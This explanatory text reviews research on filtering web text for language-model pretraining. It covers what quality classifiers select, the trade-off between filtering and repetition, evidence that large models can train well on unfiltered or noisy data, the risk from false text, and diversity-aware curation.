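*DataComp-LM* also found that filters that worked well for small models worked well for larger ones. The correlation between scores at smaller scales and scores at 6.9 billion parameters was 0.84 to 0.98. But at every scale, the pool held about 57 times as many tokens as the model would train on. Even a filter that kept 2% of the pool left enough text to train the model without a second pass, so the competition could not test what happens when the filtered text runs out.

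### What a quality classifier selects

Many developers assume that a quality classifier finds web pages like the reference text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only partly true. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of reference documents and web pages, gives a page x the score

score = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of x in the reference text and on the web. Suppose recipes make up 2% of the reference text and 4% of the web, and chemistry lessons make up 0.5% and 0.05%. Recipes score 2/6, or 0.33, and chemistry lessons 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. The filter prefers the lessons even though recipes are four times as common in the reference text. A page scores highly if it is common in the reference text compared with the web, so the filter removes what is typical of the web.

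Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with different reference sets. Stricter filtering generally raised scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. For most reference sets, however, the models' loss on the reference text, which measures their error in predicting it, first fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. For two of them, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter.

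They then split one reference set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss kept falling on the highest-scoring tenth and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring. The highest-scoring tenth was also closest in meaning to the benchmark questions. In effect, the classifier also filters the reference text, and in this case it keeps the part useful for the benchmark.

This explains another of their results. They built a large reference set from the best-matching 20% of their web text, and a model trained on it scored 50.1% on the benchmark. A second model, trained on the 1% of web text that scored highest against that reference set, reached 53.8%. Neither training run repeated any text, so more of the reference text would not have been the best training material even if it had been available.

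A high score from a quality classifier seems to reflect a style or subject that suits the benchmarks, rather than quality in every sense. Good text may be better training material even for predicting poor text, because it is easier to learn from. Nait Saada and colleagues found this in most cases when they made text worse by shuffling the words of some documents, but not when they ranked text with a quality classifier. As a result, the filter that gives the best results on benchmarks may not give the best results on general text.

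### When the filtered text runs out

A strict filter leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied this trade-off between quality and quantity in models that learn to match images with captions. They started with 128 million pairs from the web and a popular filter that keeps the 10% whose images and captions match most closely.

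When each model trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million pairs, training on unfiltered web data worked better. By then, the model trained on filtered data had gone through its pairs about 35 times, while the model trained on the full pool had gone through its pairs fewer than four times.

To predict the best filter for a given amount of compute, they sorted the pairs into groups by quality and fitted a curve to each:

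error = a × nᵇ + d

Here n is the number of pairs used in training, d is the error that no amount of data removes, and b is a negative number that measures how useful the pairs are. For the best tenth, b was −0.18, so ten times as many pairs would cut the removable error by 34%. For the worst group they tested, b was −0.10 and the cut would be 21%. Repetition makes b shrink towards zero:

b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

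where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. After about four passes, another pass over the best tenth was worth less than a first pass over the worst group. The curves recommended keeping the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer ones. These numbers may not carry over to larger pools, because such models compare every image with many captions, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool.

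In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that developers can usefully repeat good text more times if they adjust the training. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, counting repeats, and averaged the models' scores over 22 tasks.

| Passes over the text | Usual weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
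|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

With stronger weight decay, ten passes over DCLM-Baseline text beat a single pass over ten times as much text from RefinedWeb. The two studies are compatible, since ten passes are far fewer than 35. Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when text is much scarcer than compute, because a developer could then repeat the loosely filtered dataset a few times instead of the strictly filtered one many times.

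A developer can also decide how often to repeat each document. When Fang and colleagues chose 138 billion tokens from the 3.8 trillion in DCLM-Baseline, using one copy of each of the highest-ranked documents worked best. When they had only 280 billion tokens to choose from, many of them duplicates, they got better results with up to five copies of the best documents and fewer copies of weaker ones.

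They ranked pages partly by how many copies were already on the web, because people copy good pages more often. Removing all near-copies before drawing a random sample lowered the average score from 44.4 to 41.7, because widely copied pages were then no more likely to be selected than others. Penedo and colleagues had found a similar effect when they removed near-copies across all snapshots at once. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that remained contained more adverts and lists of keywords than the 90% they had removed, and a model trained on it performed worse.

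### Training on the whole pool

If strict filters become less useful as compute grows, the best filter might eventually be none. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this with a random sample of 670 million tokens from the DCLM pool. They compared the full sample with five filtered versions:

| Filter | Pages kept | Share of tokens | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
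| Stop words | those with at least two common English words such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | those without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | those a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | those that pass these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages without duplicates that also score highly for quality | 2.1% | 14 million |

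For each version, they trained models of several sizes for different numbers of steps and looked for the lowest loss, regardless of how much compute it took. They measured loss on three collections of English text, including FineWeb-Edu.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on each of the first four filtered sets than on the full sample, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the sample. The full sample was the worst choice at low compute, but with 330 million parameters or more it gave the lowest loss after enough training, and larger models reached that point earlier. The best model overall had one billion parameters and was trained on unfiltered text.

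More than 70% of the tokens in the full sample came from pages that the language classifier did not accept as English. These tokens still appear to have helped large models predict English, or at least not to have hurt them.

Mohri and colleagues also tested DCLM-Baseline with 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, because the original 14 million may be too few to train any large model, which would make the comparison unfair. Training on the full sample still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

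Another objection is that Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well models predict text. Nait Saada and colleagues found that quality classifiers improve benchmark scores more reliably than they improve text prediction. Mohri and colleagues also ran three benchmarks, including ARC-Easy, and report roughly the same trends, but these results were much noisier, and most benchmarks are too hard for models this small.

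### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of text that were worse than anything a filter would normally have to remove. For the first, they made up 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and strung them together at random. For the second, they shuffled the words of additional web pages.

Small models did worse with either kind of junk, but the gap closed as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, models trained on normal text plus up to several times as much shuffled text did better than models trained on the normal text alone, once they had trained on about 11 billion tokens. With eight shuffled pages for every normal one, the model had not overtaken the one trained on normal text alone by the end of training, but it was still improving.

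Shuffled pages contain some information. In a shuffled version of the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", the words "France" and "Paris" still occur together. The shuffled pages were also new to the model, while the alternative was another pass over pages it had already seen. Random strings contain no such information, and most mixtures containing them only approached the performance of normal text. Mixing in 20% random strings helped slightly, perhaps because it discouraged overfitting.

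The junk did leave the model with one lasting weakness, in predicting the first word of a page. After a few words, a model can detect whether a page is shuffled and predict accordingly, but for the first word it has no earlier words to go on. With twice as much shuffled text as normal text, the model predicted whole pages better than a model trained without junk, but it did not have this advantage on the first word. Mohri and colleagues do not expect larger models to overcome this.

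### Why spare capacity matters

To explain why size makes a difference, Mohri and colleagues analysed matrix factorisation, which amounts to a very simple neural network. The network predicts a list of numbers from another list, but only through r intermediate values, so r is its capacity. The data come from several tasks, such as predicting normal text and predicting junk, and the inputs of different tasks never overlap. The lowest possible error is then

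error = noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

The values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much there is to learn in each independent direction. The network can learn the r directions with the largest values, but not the rest.

Suppose 80% of the examples are junk and 20% are useful, with equally strong patterns that point in different directions. Then σ²₁ = 0.8 for the junk and σ²₂ = 0.2 for the useful examples. A network with a capacity of one learns the junk pattern, because that reduces the average error most, and learns nothing about the useful examples. With a capacity of two, it learns both patterns, so the junk does no harm.

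The result assumes that the two kinds of input are perfectly separable and that the network has unlimited data. It shows why a large model can tolerate junk, but not why shuffled pages improved large models.

Another experiment suggests that noise does take up some of a model's learning. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced a share of the training sequences with random tokens. Ordinary models learned to use random tokens to predict other random tokens, which is useless. The researchers first trained some other models briefly on artificial sequences with simple regularities, generated by 1,000 small networks with random parameters. When these models were later trained on the noisy text, their attention to links between random tokens gradually decreased.

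After a warm-up of 65 million tokens, a one-billion-parameter model trained on text with 15% noise needed 49% less text to reach the same loss. Part of the saving is unrelated to noise, because the warm-up also helped smaller models that trained on clean text. Mohri and colleagues added junk to normal text, but here the noise replaced normal text, so a higher noise level also left less text to learn from.

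### Irrelevant text and false text

Mohri and colleagues expect large models to tolerate only some kinds of bad data. Irrelevant text changes p(x), how often each kind of input appears, but not p(y | x), the relation between input and label. For example, a page of random letters doesn't affect the right continuation of "The capital of France is", but a page that completes the sentence with "Copenhagen" changes p(y | x), and a larger model will learn that wrong answer more faithfully.

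They express this with a formula that treats a trained model as taking a vote among similar training texts. Let P be the share of those texts that contain the right answer. A filter lowers the loss on the question by

−log[P + (1 − P) × (share of wrong texts kept) / (share of right texts kept)]

If 60% of the similar texts are right, and the filter keeps 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the gain is −log(0.6 + 0.4 × 1/3), or 0.31. If 99% are right, the gain from the same filter is only 0.007. There is no gain if a filter keeps equal shares of right and wrong texts, and the model gets worse if the filter removes a larger share of the right ones. By this argument, removing spam improves a large model's answers only if the spam contradicts the right answers.

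Mohri and colleagues estimated how much web text contradicts known facts by searching Common Crawl for pages that shared rare keywords with MMLU questions. They then used GPT-5 mini, a small language model, to compare each page with the correct answer. The table gives the average number of pages per question.

| Subject | Pages supporting the answer | Pages contradicting it | Related or unrelated pages |
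|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 | 20.72 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 | 27.55 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 | 24.47 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 | 25.53 |

In the last three subjects, 6–8% of the pages that took a position contradicted the right answer. The check was small, and exam questions with rare keywords probably attract less misinformation than other topics. The share could be much higher for a popular medical myth. Mohri and colleagues did not train any models on false statements, so their formula remains untested on such data.

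### How much compute it would take

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny compared with the 240 trillion in the full pool, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison between unfiltered text and RefinedWeb for samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to seven billion parameters. For a model with one billion parameters, unfiltered text gave better results than RefinedWeb after about one pass with the smallest sample, three passes with two billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. With 80 million parameters and the largest sample, unfiltered text apparently never gives better results.

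They extended these trends to the full pool in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes. In both extrapolations, unfiltered text overtakes RefinedWeb near 10³⁰ FLOPs. The largest training runs they cite used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, 2,000 times less. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹-FLOP runs by 2030.

The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it looks because the same compute can correspond to very different models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so at 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOPs would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters, using 42 passes over the pool. With only four passes, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Both estimates also extrapolate a trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested.

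Unlike the full pool, the small samples also contained few duplicates. Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of one version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many web files. A developer who trained on all of Common Crawl would therefore repeat some pages far more often than others, with the drawbacks of uneven repetition. The pool also dates from before 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text.

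Mohri and colleagues tested only dense models, which use every parameter for every token. They note that models that activate only some of their parameters at a time, as many large models do, may be less stable and need more careful choice of data. They also did not test any later stage of training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. They still expect filtering to be important when compute is limited, as it currently is for everyone.

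### Between keeping and discarding

Strict filters can remove whole kinds of good text. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that quality classifiers may discard good text in dialect or colloquial language, which reduces coverage. Developers can adjust their filters to keep more good text.

In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of variety by sorting pages into 26 broad topics. The three most common topics made up 48% of FineWeb-Edu but only 26.5% of their own dataset. Measured by entropy, Common Crawl was as varied as a collection with about 22 equally common topics, and FineWeb-Edu was as varied as one with about 13.

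They traced some of the waste to simple rules. For example, a rule meant to catch garbled pages rejects those with too few letters, so it also rejects pages full of mathematical formulas. The traditional rules would have kept 32.6% of their documents. After they relaxed some rules, dropped others and exempted pages on mathematics, science and programming, 87.3% remained. They then removed badly written pages with a classifier and near-copies with two further methods, one of which compares meaning instead of wording. Finally, they drew pages at random with a weight of

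0.6 × quality + 0.4 × diversity

adjusted to favour the highest scores further. The diversity score is higher for pages that have few close neighbours in meaning.

Three-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens of the resulting dataset averaged 48.1% on ten benchmarks, compared with 46.2% for DCLM-Baseline and 44.3% for FineWeb-Edu. The lead over DCLM-Baseline was about the same after a trillion tokens. DCLM-Baseline's topics were slightly more varied by the same measure, so greater variety cannot explain that lead. Replacing the weighted draw with a uniform one lowered the scores, and so did leaving out the comparison of meanings.

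Another option is to rewrite web pages. Niklaus and colleagues had small language models turn pages into tables, lists of questions and answers, tutorials or mathematical word problems, then trained new models on an equal mix of rewritten and original text. All four formats beat DCLM-Baseline, which averaged 13.8 on their benchmarks, and word problems did best with 15.3. The quality of the pages before rewriting mattered little as long as the original text in the other half of the mix was good, so rewriting may make pages that a filter would discard usable. But the benchmarks do not measure whether the rewritten pages are still true, and any errors introduced by rewriting would add false text, which Mohri and colleagues expect to harm even large models.
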